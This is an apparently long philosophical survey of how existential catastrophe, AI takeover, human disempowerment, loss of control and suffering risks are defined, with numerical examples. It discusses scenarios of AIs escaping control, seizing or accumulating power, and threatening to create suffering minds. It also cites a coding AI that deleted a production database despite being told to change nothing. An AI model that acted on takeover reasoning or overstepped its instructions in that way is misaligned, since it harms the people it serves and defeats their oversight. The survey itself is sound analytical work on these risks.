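Another solution is to define the catastrophe using objective chances. The chance of recovery collapsed when the regime took over, whether or not anyone knew, and the later discovery did not lower it further. But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the chance of whatever actually happens is always 1, and no event can change it. The definition would then have to use the looser chances found in descriptions of politics and society, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between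 one out of three and even". Greaves thinks this approach could work, but it requires choosing a level of description, and she finds the evidential version less complicated.

### A dictatorship with a way out

Because most of the literature refers to lost potential, Greaves also asks whether potential could differ from expected value. On one reading, which Ord considered, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible.

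Her case against it is called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. Give the future an expected value of 100 before the takeover, the best possible future a value of 200, and extinction a value of 0. Afterwards there is a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 5 and a 1 per cent chance of the best one. The expected value is

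0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 4.95 + 2 = 6.95.

The takeover has destroyed about 93 per cent of the expected value. But the best possible future is still worth 200, so on this reading humanity's potential is undiminished and nothing catastrophic has happened, which can't be right. Greaves adds that, strictly speaking, almost nothing ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly.

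The case is also a problem for definitions that require complete irreversibility. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper on degrees of losing control over AI, treats existential catastrophe as the "natural boundary" of its strictest category, which covers harms from which no later action could ever let society recover. That category would exclude a regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling and a takeover by AIs that people had a slim hope of defeating.

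Another reading equates potential with how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, since many existential catastrophes worry people because nobody expects humanity to act for the best, and this reading ignores that danger by assuming it will. Her remaining reading weights every future by its probability, which makes potential the same as expected value. She would therefore drop the word "potential" from the official definition.

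In their own version of the case, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the later loss of the hope of escape as a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the remaining expected value. The size of the loss depends on how much life under the regime is worth. With the same numbers as before, where that value is 5, losing the hope of escape lowers the expected value from 6.95 to 5, a loss of only 28 per cent. If the value is 1, the expected value falls from 2.99 to 1, a loss of two thirds, and their conclusion holds.

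### A takeover that everyone expected

Under a definition based on expected value, whether a takeover counts as a catastrophe depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose a good future is worth 1, a future after an AI takeover is worth 0.1, and extinction is worth 0. The takeover is equally bad in every row of this table, and only its prior probability changes.

| Probability of takeover beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Expected value after takeover | Share destroyed |
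|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.109 | 0.1 | 8% |

In the first row, the expected value before the takeover is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the takeover lowers it by 0.81. In the third row, the expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the takeover lowers it by 0.09. With α at one half, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if people thought it 10 per cent likely, but not if they thought it 90 per cent likely. With α at 90 per cent it never counts as one, because a takeover future still has a tenth of the value of a good one.

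Conversely, Greaves notes that when a bad outcome is nearly certain, it is close to the status quo, and escaping it would be the dramatic change. In the third row, avoiding the takeover would raise expected value from 0.19 to 1, which makes it an existential eucatastrophe. In the first row, the increase would be only from 0.91 to 1.

A takeover could stop being a catastrophe because people saw it coming. This sounds absurd, but part of the explanation is that the catastrophe may have happened earlier. Suppose the release of one AI system raises the probability of takeover from 10 to 90 per cent. That alone lowers expected value from 0.91 to 0.19, a loss of 79 per cent, so the release was an existential catastrophe even though nobody has lost any power yet. Ord similarly dates slow disasters such as climate change by the point of no return.

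This explanation fails if the danger builds up gradually. Suppose three decisions raise the probability of takeover from 10 to 50, then to 75, then to 90 per cent, and the takeover follows. The three decisions and the takeover destroy 40, 41, 42 and 47 per cent, respectively, of the expected value remaining before each. Together they destroy 89 per cent of humanity's original expected value, though no single step passes a threshold of one half.

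The obvious fix is to treat the whole sequence as one event and judge it by the evidence available before it began. Greaves suggests something similar for a related problem. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since, the probabilities people hold in 2023 already take it into account, so supposing that it happened doesn't change them. She says one can still ask whether the takeover *was* an existential catastrophe relative to what people knew before it happened. Anyone who calls an AI takeover an existential catastrophe in this sense should therefore state the date from which they are judging it.

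### Whose idea of value?

All of these definitions, except those based on extinction, depend on a judgement about which futures are good. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper they reworked as a book chapter, that the field has made this judgement on everyone's behalf. They trace its main definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach. This combines transhumanism, which values exploring posthuman ways of life, with total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being, and strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations the effects on the far future should decide what we do. They think few people hold all three views.

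Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technological progress. This would count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's classification, which puts it in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. The example counts against Bostrom's claim that the other classes are comparable in seriousness to extinction, though he also says that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition and that extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive classes.

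Cremer and Kemp think definitions based only on "potential" or "value" can be worse than Bostrom's, though they look more neutral. Readers can easily see and reject Bostrom's commitment to technological maturity, but an undefined word may carry moral assumptions that even the researcher has not noticed. Ord, for example, counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. Ord also wants humanity to reach safety first and then spend a long time reflecting on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't know whether they are safe from losing their potential until they know what it is. They accept that this problem matters less for a threat like an asteroid strike, which would destroy almost every future that anyone might want.

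They propose separating the ethical questions, about whether extinction would be bad and which forms of society are good, from the scientific study of how global catastrophes and extinction might happen. Clearer categories would also prevent some errors. For example, the media have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

Greaves partly answers this critique in discussing purely descriptive definitions, although she was responding to a suggestion from colleagues rather than to the critique itself. A definition free of moral terms might be more welcome in scientific settings, but the only existing ones are based on extinction, which she considers too narrow. She would keep a value-laden concept for deciding which events matter, then study those events, such as an AI lock-in, in more neutral language. This is fairly close to what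 Cremer and Kemp want, except that her approach openly starts with a moral judgement.

A descriptive definition would also leave the moral disagreement unresolved. People would agree on which events were existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they were. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either definition.

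A descriptive list also reflects the values of whoever writes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, each of which can be described without saying how bad it is. Separating them is useful because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. But anyone who lists disempowerment as an existential catastrophe has judged that it belongs in the same category as extinction. Greaves makes a small judgment of this kind when she adds to her preferred definition that the loss must be permanent, partly to exclude an enormous but short-lived burst of suffering.

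Cremer and Kemp are right that these words carry moral assumptions, but it is hard to see how any definition that covers dystopias could avoid them. They suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which is also a moral judgement, though a less controversial one. This approach would cover a takeover that left most people in misery, but it helps much less with case C, in which people live in permanent comfort under AI rule. Someone who cares only about well-being might value that future at 90 out of 100, while someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good future might value it at 5. The formula then gives opposite results for the same facts.

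## Catastrophe as the permanent loss of human control

One can call case C a catastrophe without estimating how well people live in it. Some people think that power over one's own future matters in itself, so losing it permanently is a disaster even if no one dies or suffers. Carlsmith's premise that disempowering all of humanity would be an existential catastrophe is close to this view. But "disempowerment" can refer to several different losses, and a takeover could cause some without the others.

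### Three kinds of disempowerment

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) starts from two ideas of power that philosophers have long distinguished. One person has *power over* another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, regardless of who else is involved.

Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and to help their careers. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. Some philosophers think people are dominated as soon as someone could control them illegitimately, even if no one ever does. Bales thinks AIs that ran the economy and the army without caring about people would plausibly dominate people in this sense, so he concentrates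 on whether the AIs would use their power.

His second kind of disempowerment, incapacitation, is a loss of "power to". People are incapacitated when they can no longer build a good life, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.

The third kind is disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If one human dictator ruled the world, nearly everyone would be powerless, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense because a human would still be making those decisions.

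The three don't always occur together. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. People still govern themselves and live well, but have no say in most of what happens in the galaxy.

### Why AI power need not make people powerless

One tempting argument is that AIs will gain a great deal of power, and whenever one party gains power another loses it, so people will lose theirs.

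Bales points out that the argument is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses. The first premise is true of domination, which requires a victim, but false of "power to", since a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients gain years of healthy life. But AIs are usually expected to seek power because money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, which is a claim about "power to". An AI could therefore become enormously capable without making people any less capable.

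To repair the argument, one can add the premise that AIs would want power over people as a means to other things. People could work for an AI, and they could also shut it down or build a competitor. This gives the AI a reason to control people only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through this zone. But any AI able to overpower humanity might already be so capable that it had nothing to gain from controlling anyone.

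Force would also have to work better than trade. Wars harm even the winners, and people under attack would fight back with whatever AIs they still controlled. An AI that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it, which could leave its workers with more power to live as they liked. Bales adds that trade can be a way to gain power over others, though explaining how this would disempower humanity takes further argument.

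Another way to repair the argument works even if people are neither useful nor dangerous to AIs. AIs and people both need land, energy and raw materials. How much an AI would take depends on the scope of its goals. A stock-trading system might have the narrow goal of advising on one trade within the next minute, or the broad goal of making as much money as possible, by any method and for as long as it can. Only the broad goal gives it a reason to keep acquiring resources without limit. An AI with that goal could take what people need to live on without giving anyone orders.

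Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AIs are vastly more capable than people and have unlimited ambitions, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative. He is cautious about whether powerful AI would lead to takeover. If AIs did seize effectively all power over civilisation, humanity would be disenfranchised by definition, though it is unclear whether they would also order people about or deprive them of what they need.

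He also mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad. A cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from the loss of democratic control. In the galaxy example, he isn't sure that "disempowerment" is the right word, since people can still create a flourishing civilisation. He considers a mixed society in which AIs have moral status and greatly outnumber people. It might then be just for the AIs to have most of the influence, but that wouldn't make it desirable to create such a society.

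### Losing power without a seizure

AIs might also end up with most of the power without seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

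If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than humans, companies and states would no longer depend on human workers. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to competitors that didn't. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes would reinforce one another, since companies could spend their growing profits on influencing politics and public opinion, weakening the institutions that might have restrained them.

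Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may become richer but direct an ever smaller share of the economy, until almost all activity serves purposes that mean nothing to them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. People in this situation would be in much the same position as those in case C.

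Gradual disempowerment could end in a takeover, though it is not one itself. If people tried to take back control of their companies and ministries and the AIs running them refused, that refusal would be a seizure of power, even though the AIs would already hold most of the power by then.

### Handing decisions to AI that wants what people want

Tom Davidson is not convinced that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people would still own capital after their wages disappeared. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if AIs earned wages, states could tax them. The few dozen people who lead the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to avoid losing everything. He therefore thinks the convincing versions of the story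 either involve misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that a version in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely.

Davidson also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims could make better decisions, which might give them more effective control over what happens to them. He suggests that letting humans decide may come to look as risky as letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

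Kulveit replied in the comments that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AIs serve the state as an institution, the politicians nominally in charge may end up rubber-stamping the AIs' decisions. If the AIs serve a particular person, such as the president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship. He compares the first possibility to the British monarchy, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power through subtle drift, since Charles I was beheaded and rebels overthrew James II. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as a model of *gradual* loss, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's other point, that formal authority can long outlast real power.

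Davidson is right that delegating a decision is not the same as losing control of it. A saver who lets a fund manager pick her investments is still in control if she can dismiss him. The danger in Kulveit's examples is that people can no longer realistically dismiss the system, either because nobody understands it well enough to replace it or because everyone depends on it.

A harder case is one in which people freely and permanently hand authority to an AI whose goals exactly match theirs. This wouldn't be a takeover, because they consented, and they might live very well. But their descendants would have had no part in the choice, and if they came to want something else, they would need the AI's agreement to get it. Anyone who values self-government in itself has a reason to object, however well the AI behaves.

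### Sudden and accumulated disasters

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a different distinction between fast and slow catastrophes. The conventional *decisive* hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event caused by very powerful AI leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

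Researchers usually classify the smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, as social or ethical risks. For example, years of fabricated news might leave a country's people unwilling to believe their government, while automation shrinks the tax base. A cyberattack on the power grid, which the country could once have recovered from in a week, might then bring down its banks and food distribution as well.

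Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it ends differently. Kulveit and colleagues describe a civilisation that may keep growing without human direction, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account civilisation breaks down and no AI needs to be in control afterwards. An accumulative catastrophe is therefore not a takeover. Kasirzadeh associates decisive catastrophes with takeover, but they might not be takeovers either. For example, an AI could release a pathogen that killed everyone and then stop working when the power stations failed.

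Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as an example of the conventional view because Ord understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Ord's view still covers slow disasters, which he dates by their point of no return. The more serious difficulty is that an accumulative disaster may not have a clear point of no return. The last trigger may be minor, and perhaps no single earlier disruption did most of the damage. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical threshold, so it would be hard to tell in advance whether a society was approaching it.

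### What "loss of control" covers

Governments and AI companies talk about "loss of control" more often than disempowerment, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the term covers a chatbot getting around one of its own safety restrictions.

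The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, sets a much higher bar. It applies the term to scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* pointed out that this left it unclear whether a scenario would count if recovery were possible but very costly. The new wording makes clear that extremely costly recoveries do count.

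*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts this definition because it excludes minor incidents. The paper adds that scenarios in which people can never regain control won't always end in extinction. Some would end in dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity, and those outcomes would be permanent.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, this has arguably happened already, for example when a coding AI wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. This was not a takeover, and it wouldn't count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition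 either, because people easily regained control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also limits its main discussion to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. It treats *passive* loss, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI, as a separate subject related to human autonomy. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is passive loss under these definitions.

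Chin and colleagues define control by whether people can set and achieve goals, rather than by what the AI is doing. On their account, people must be able to change their goals, and must have a working process for observing the world, deciding what to do and acting on it. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the organisations they rely on must be pursuing compatible goals. A goal that would come about without any action, such as the sun rising, doesn't count.

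Each approach can count a case as a loss of control when the other does not. Suppose an AI escapes onto servers around the world, where nobody can remove it, and does nothing but solve chess problems. It is permanently outside anyone's control, but people can still achieve nearly everything they could before. Now suppose criminals use an AI to flood the courts with fake evidence until trials become impossible. The public has lost control of its justice system, even though the AI does exactly what its owners tell it to do.

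The approach of Chin and colleagues is more informative for judging a takeover, because it requires one to say who has lost control and of what. It is less useful as a warning, because by their account people have been losing control in this sense for a long time, and AI far below human level can add to the loss. Someone told only that "control has been lost" would therefore learn little about how serious the situation is.

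Measuring seriousness is difficult too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* examined 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic damage. The researchers used that estimate as a measure of both how severe a scenario was and how hard it would be to stop. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. A measure based on economic damage would also work poorly for case C, where the economy may be thriving.

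### Three permanent endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define three outcomes that people often confuse. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible collapse means that any survivors permanently lack the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation, even one unlike today's. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic way to regain it, though people might still be numerous and prosperous.

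The outcomes can overlap, but none has to lead to another. Even if AI wrecked the world's institutions, scattered survivors might live, and their descendants might eventually rebuild.

A claim that a loss of control is permanent also needs a reason to think that people could no longer challenge AIs' decisions or change how decisions are made. Evidence that AIs make most important decisions shows only that people have delegated a great deal. A low estimated chance of recovery isn't enough either, because unlikely recoveries sometimes happen.

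Sienicki and Sienicki also explain how gradual disempowerment can go missing from an estimate of existential risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and that if it does, there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes. The existential risk from such catastrophes is

0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02,

or 2 per cent. But people might also lose power permanently without any catastrophe of this kind. If the chance of that is 3 per cent, the total is 5 per cent, and an analyst who looked only at sudden disasters would have missed more than half of it. The numbers are invented, but the omission is easy to make, because most scenarios of AI risk begin with a disaster.

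### Comfort without influence

Case C fits the definition of permanent disempowerment exactly, since people have no influence and never will. Humanity is also disenfranchised in Bales's sense. People are dominated at least in the weaker sense, because the AIs took power against people's wishes and could harm them at any time. It is less clear whether they are incapacitated. They have food, friends and free time, but someone whose idea of a good life includes helping to run a country can no longer live that life.

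Under the definition used by Chin and colleagues, people in case C keep control at one level and lose it at another. They can still decide to plant an orchard and then plant it, but they do not control their own comfort, because they will be comfortable whatever they do.

None of this settles whether case C is a *catastrophe*. The most obvious reason to want control is that it protects people. Those who can't vote out their rulers, go on strike or switch off the machines depend entirely on the rulers' goodwill. But in case C the comfort lasts by stipulation, so this reason doesn't apply. The remaining reason is that self-government is valuable for its own sake, which a person who cares only about well-being can consistently reject.

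The people living through the takeover wouldn't know that their comfort would last, however. They would know that misaligned AIs had just taken permanent power, and that so far the AIs were treating them well. Take someone who values a future of lasting comfort at 90 and one in which the AIs later turn on people at 5. If they think there is only a 30 per cent chance that the comfort will last, the expected value is

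0.30 × 90 + 0.70 × 5 = 30.5.

If people who care only about well-being valued the future at 90 before the takeover, the takeover has destroyed about two thirds of that value, even though they see nothing wrong with powerlessness as such. If they give the comfort an 80 per cent chance of lasting, the expected value is 73 and the loss is less than a fifth. For them, whether case C is a catastrophe depends largely on how far anyone could trust rulers that nobody could remove. People who value self-government for its own sake can call it a catastrophe whether or not the comfort lasts.

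### When a few people hold the power

In case F, a small group of people uses AI to take permanent power. Rulers have always needed other people to do their fighting and their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that even very brutal societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they still relied on people. A group whose AIs did all the work would not have that limit.

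Davidson thinks power could also become this concentrated without a deliberate coup, if the owners of capital let competition take its course and everyone else lost their income and influence. This would not fit case F, because nobody seizes power, but the rest of the population could end up just as powerless.

Definitions that treat case C as a loss of control often give a different result for case F.

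| Definition | Case C | Case F |
|---|---|---|
| Disenfranchisement (Bales) | yes | no, because some people still steer civilisation |
| Domination (Bales) | yes, at least in the weaker sense | yes, for everyone outside the group |
| Loss of control (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | yes | no, because the group controls the AIs |
| Loss of control (Chin and colleagues) | yes, for humanity as a whole | yes for most people, no for the group |
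| Permanent disempowerment (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*) | yes | unclear |

The last entry is unclear because Sienicki and Sienicki define the loss for humanity as a whole and don't specify how influence must be distributed among people. If ten people decide everything, it is debatable whether "humanity" has kept any influence.

Someone who calls case C a catastrophe because people can no longer govern themselves should say the same about case F. Nearly everyone has lost the same thing as in case C, and having human rulers does little to make up for that. Whether the rulers are people or AIs still matters because it affects what they are likely to do with their power.

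Forethought leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. In its essay, Davidson argues that present-day AI models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people, because developers reward them for behaving well, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. The people most likely to take over the world would also be worse than average, and some might be vengeful or sadistic, but an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel.

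A similar selection effect applies to AIs. An AI that has taken over is one whose training failed in at least one important respect, so the good behavior of ordinary models is weak evidence of how it would act. Davidson replies that training might fail to make an AI defer to people but still give it decent values. That is possible, but he also expects future systems to learn mainly from automated tasks that reward productivity, which could leave them with goals that waste much of the future. People also know roughly what other people enjoy, including friendship, love and games, while the range of values an AI might have is much wider. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay recalled that forum members who had considered the question earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover.

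The essay is labelled a rough research note, and its conclusion is tentative. The evidence from current models seems too weak to support even a tentative preference, because nobody has observed the values of an AI that could take over and chose to.

The two dangers are also connected. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's work on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned AIs to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AIs to carry out the seizure, with few people available to keep the AIs in check, and if the AIs then kept the power, the coup would have become an AI takeover. The commenter adds that if the AIs handed over the power, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

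## Catastrophe as suffering on an enormous scale

Some researchers worry more about how much suffering an event causes than about human extinction or disempowerment. They count suffering by anyone, including animals and any software that turns out to have feelings. They call the danger of suffering on a cosmic scale a suffering risk, or s-risk.

### How the idea developed

Tomasik (2011) argued in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* that settling space would probably increase total suffering. Many people want humanity to spread through the cosmos anyway, so he recommended trying to make that future good instead of trying to stop it.

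David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued for treating suffering risks as a separate category in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The paper came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused mainly on such risks and then called the Foundational Research Institute. Althaus and Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition of existential risk groups events that lead to vast suffering with extinction, although many people would not consider extinction the worst possible outcome.

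The conference talk *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) uses Bostrom's scales of scope and severity to make a similar point. Some outcomes are more severe than death, since being tortured for the rest of one's life is arguably worse than dying in a car crash. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients considered being unable to get out of bed, or relying on a feeding tube, worse than death. If a life can be worse than not existing, a civilisation full of such lives could be worse than a world with no one in it.

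They also quote estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If even a tiny fraction of those minds lived in misery, their total suffering would far exceed that of everyone in Earth's history.

### Two definitions of suffering risk

Daniel, like Sotala and Gloor, defined a suffering risk as the risk of an outcome with so much severe suffering that it would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. According to MichaelA, the Center still used this definition in December 2019. By September 2022, Gloor had called it outdated. The later definition covers events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, a probability-weighted average, rather than past suffering.

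Gloor explained the change in a comment on MichaelA's post. He imagined a galaxy-wide utopia where people still get occasional headaches. If 10²⁵ minds lived around one star and each had one headache a year, that star alone would have roughly a hundred trillion headaches a year for every human who has ever lived. The utopia could therefore count as a suffering risk under the old definition, which makes it sound as though someone ought to prevent the utopia. The Center never meant that, but many people told its researchers that the definition was off-putting. Gloor also argued that suffering risks in general look unimportant if the term covers problems too small to be a priority even for people devoted to reducing suffering.

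Both 2017 definitions require *severe* suffering, which would exclude most headaches. But the example still works if one inhabitant in a billion has an agonising disease. There would then be 10¹⁶ such patients around each star, in what most people would still call a utopia.

The later definition can exclude these cases. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a future with a million units of suffering, and very little suffering otherwise, expected future suffering is about 10,000 units. Headaches that add up to 10 units are a thousandth of that, so they no longer count.

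However, a definition based on expectations has trouble with disasters that everyone expects. Suppose a takeover is 99 per cent likely and would cause 100 units of suffering, while everything else in the future will cause 1 unit. Expected future suffering is

0.99 × 100 + 1 = 100.

If the takeover happens, the total is 101 units, only 1 per cent more than people expected, so on this reading a nearly certain disaster would not be a suffering risk. It is more sensible to compare the future with the takeover to the future without it. The difference is 100 units, as much as the expected total, so the takeover counts as a suffering risk.

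The Center's wording allows both readings. Under the second, learning that some other, far worse event was likely would raise expected suffering, so the takeover might, oddly, stop counting as a suffering risk even though it would be just as bad as before.

The Center also limits the comparison to suffering that people's actions could affect. Otherwise, if enormous numbers of beings were suffering in unreachable galaxies, nothing that happened here would be significant by comparison.

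### Why suffering risks are not simply existential risks

Daniel introduced suffering risks as the worst subclass of existential risks. The published version of his talk now adds that whether they are a subclass depends on what one means by humanity's "potential". It gives the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity has reached its full potential, so there has been no existential catastrophe. There has still been a suffering catastrophe, because a quarter of the universe is in misery.

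The disagreement is about how to weigh suffering against happiness. Let a universe full of happiness be worth 1 and a universe full of suffering be worth −*w*. The mixed universe is then worth 0.75 − 0.25*w*. If *w* is 1, so that suffering and happiness count equally, the result is 0.5. If *w* is 3, the result is 0, the same as an empty universe, and if *w* is 10, the result is −1.75.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more lopsided example, in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. It classes this as a suffering risk but not an existential one. There are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so only someone who gave suffering extraordinary weight would think the event had ruined the future. But MichaelA notes that on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of almost eliminating suffering might be an existential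 catastrophe.

Greaves also separates the two categories with a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering". A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, all of whom live in unmitigated torture. They outnumber all the people expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

If there are enough victims, the sadist reduces expected value by as much as human extinction would, so the event is an existential catastrophe under Greaves's formula. But the future from 2200 onwards is as good as it would have been without the sadist. The event therefore does not qualify if an existential catastrophe must also be permanent, meaning that it makes every later period much worse. Greaves thinks excluding it might be useful, because she considers the case unrealistic and wants to direct attention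 to realistic dangers.

AI may make the case less far-fetched. Daniel opens his talk with a scene from *Black Mirror* in which a man speeds up time for a copied human mind, so that it endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If software minds can suffer at such speeds, an AI that held power for only ten years could cause immense suffering. A definition of catastrophe that requires permanence would exclude this outcome, even though it would be one of the worst things that could happen.

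### From takeover to suffering

Most accounts of how an AI takeover could cause suffering on this scale assume that software can suffer. Daniel reports that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow this in principle. Sotala and Gloor add that if a very simple program can suffer, an AI that didn't care about suffering would probably create a great deal of it by accident. Suffering would be rarer if it required something special, such as a particular kind of self-model.

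An AI could cause suffering on this scale by running simulations. It might study human psychology by simulating people in such detail that they are conscious, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". The AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens. If the simulated animals had feelings, the simulation would repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

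The AI would also need workers, such as robots or programs that carry out parts of its plans. Pain teaches people not to touch a hot plate, and an AI might build something like pain into its workers if that were the most efficient way to control them. Sotala and Gloor suggest that such workers might have little pleasure to make up for it, since an AI that wanted obedient workers might have little use for joy. They base this on a psychological theory in which fear and anger prompt specific actions, while joy encourages people to play and build skills and friendships.

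This is a long chain of guesses. Evolution produced pain without foresight, and a skilled engineer might find a painless way to guide behaviour. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Sotala and Gloor also cite, thinks minds could be motivated entirely by differences between degrees of bliss.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the same processes could produce happy minds by accident, but argues that far fewer arrangements of matter contain something people would value highly than contain strong suffering. For example, many people would see little value in an isolated mind that had a few seconds of intense happiness and nothing else. This argument works for people who want happiness to be part of a meaningful life, but it is weaker for those who think only pleasure and pain matter, because they would count a few seconds of bliss as much as a few seconds of equally intense agony.

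Conflict between powerful agents could cause suffering even if none of them wanted it for its own sake. If one agent cares about suffering and another doesn't, the second can threaten to create miserable minds unless it gets its way. If the first gives in, nobody has to suffer, but if it refuses, the second may carry out the threat. This seems more likely if several AIs with different aims share power than if one AI controls everything, because a single AI in control would have nobody left to threaten, except perhaps alien civilizations.

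An AI with nearly right aims could also cause great suffering. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would value minds only as tools, but one that has learned most of what people value might fill the galaxy with minds and then treat them badly because of a single mistake. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such values could permit terrible suffering for the sake of propriety. An even simpler failure is a flipped sign, which would be enough to make an AI with an accurate internal model of human values pursue the opposite of those values.

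Some philosophers might not consider this a mistake. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total surplus of happiness over suffering, and Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took both ideas literally might use suffering robots to settle space if designing painless ones would take longer.

Near misses are troubling because partial progress in giving AIs human values could make the worst outcomes more likely. An AI with completely alien aims might kill everyone, but it would have less reason to create beings that resemble us. No one knows how large this effect is, or whether an AI with aims so close to human values would be likely to seize power.

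### Suffering under human control

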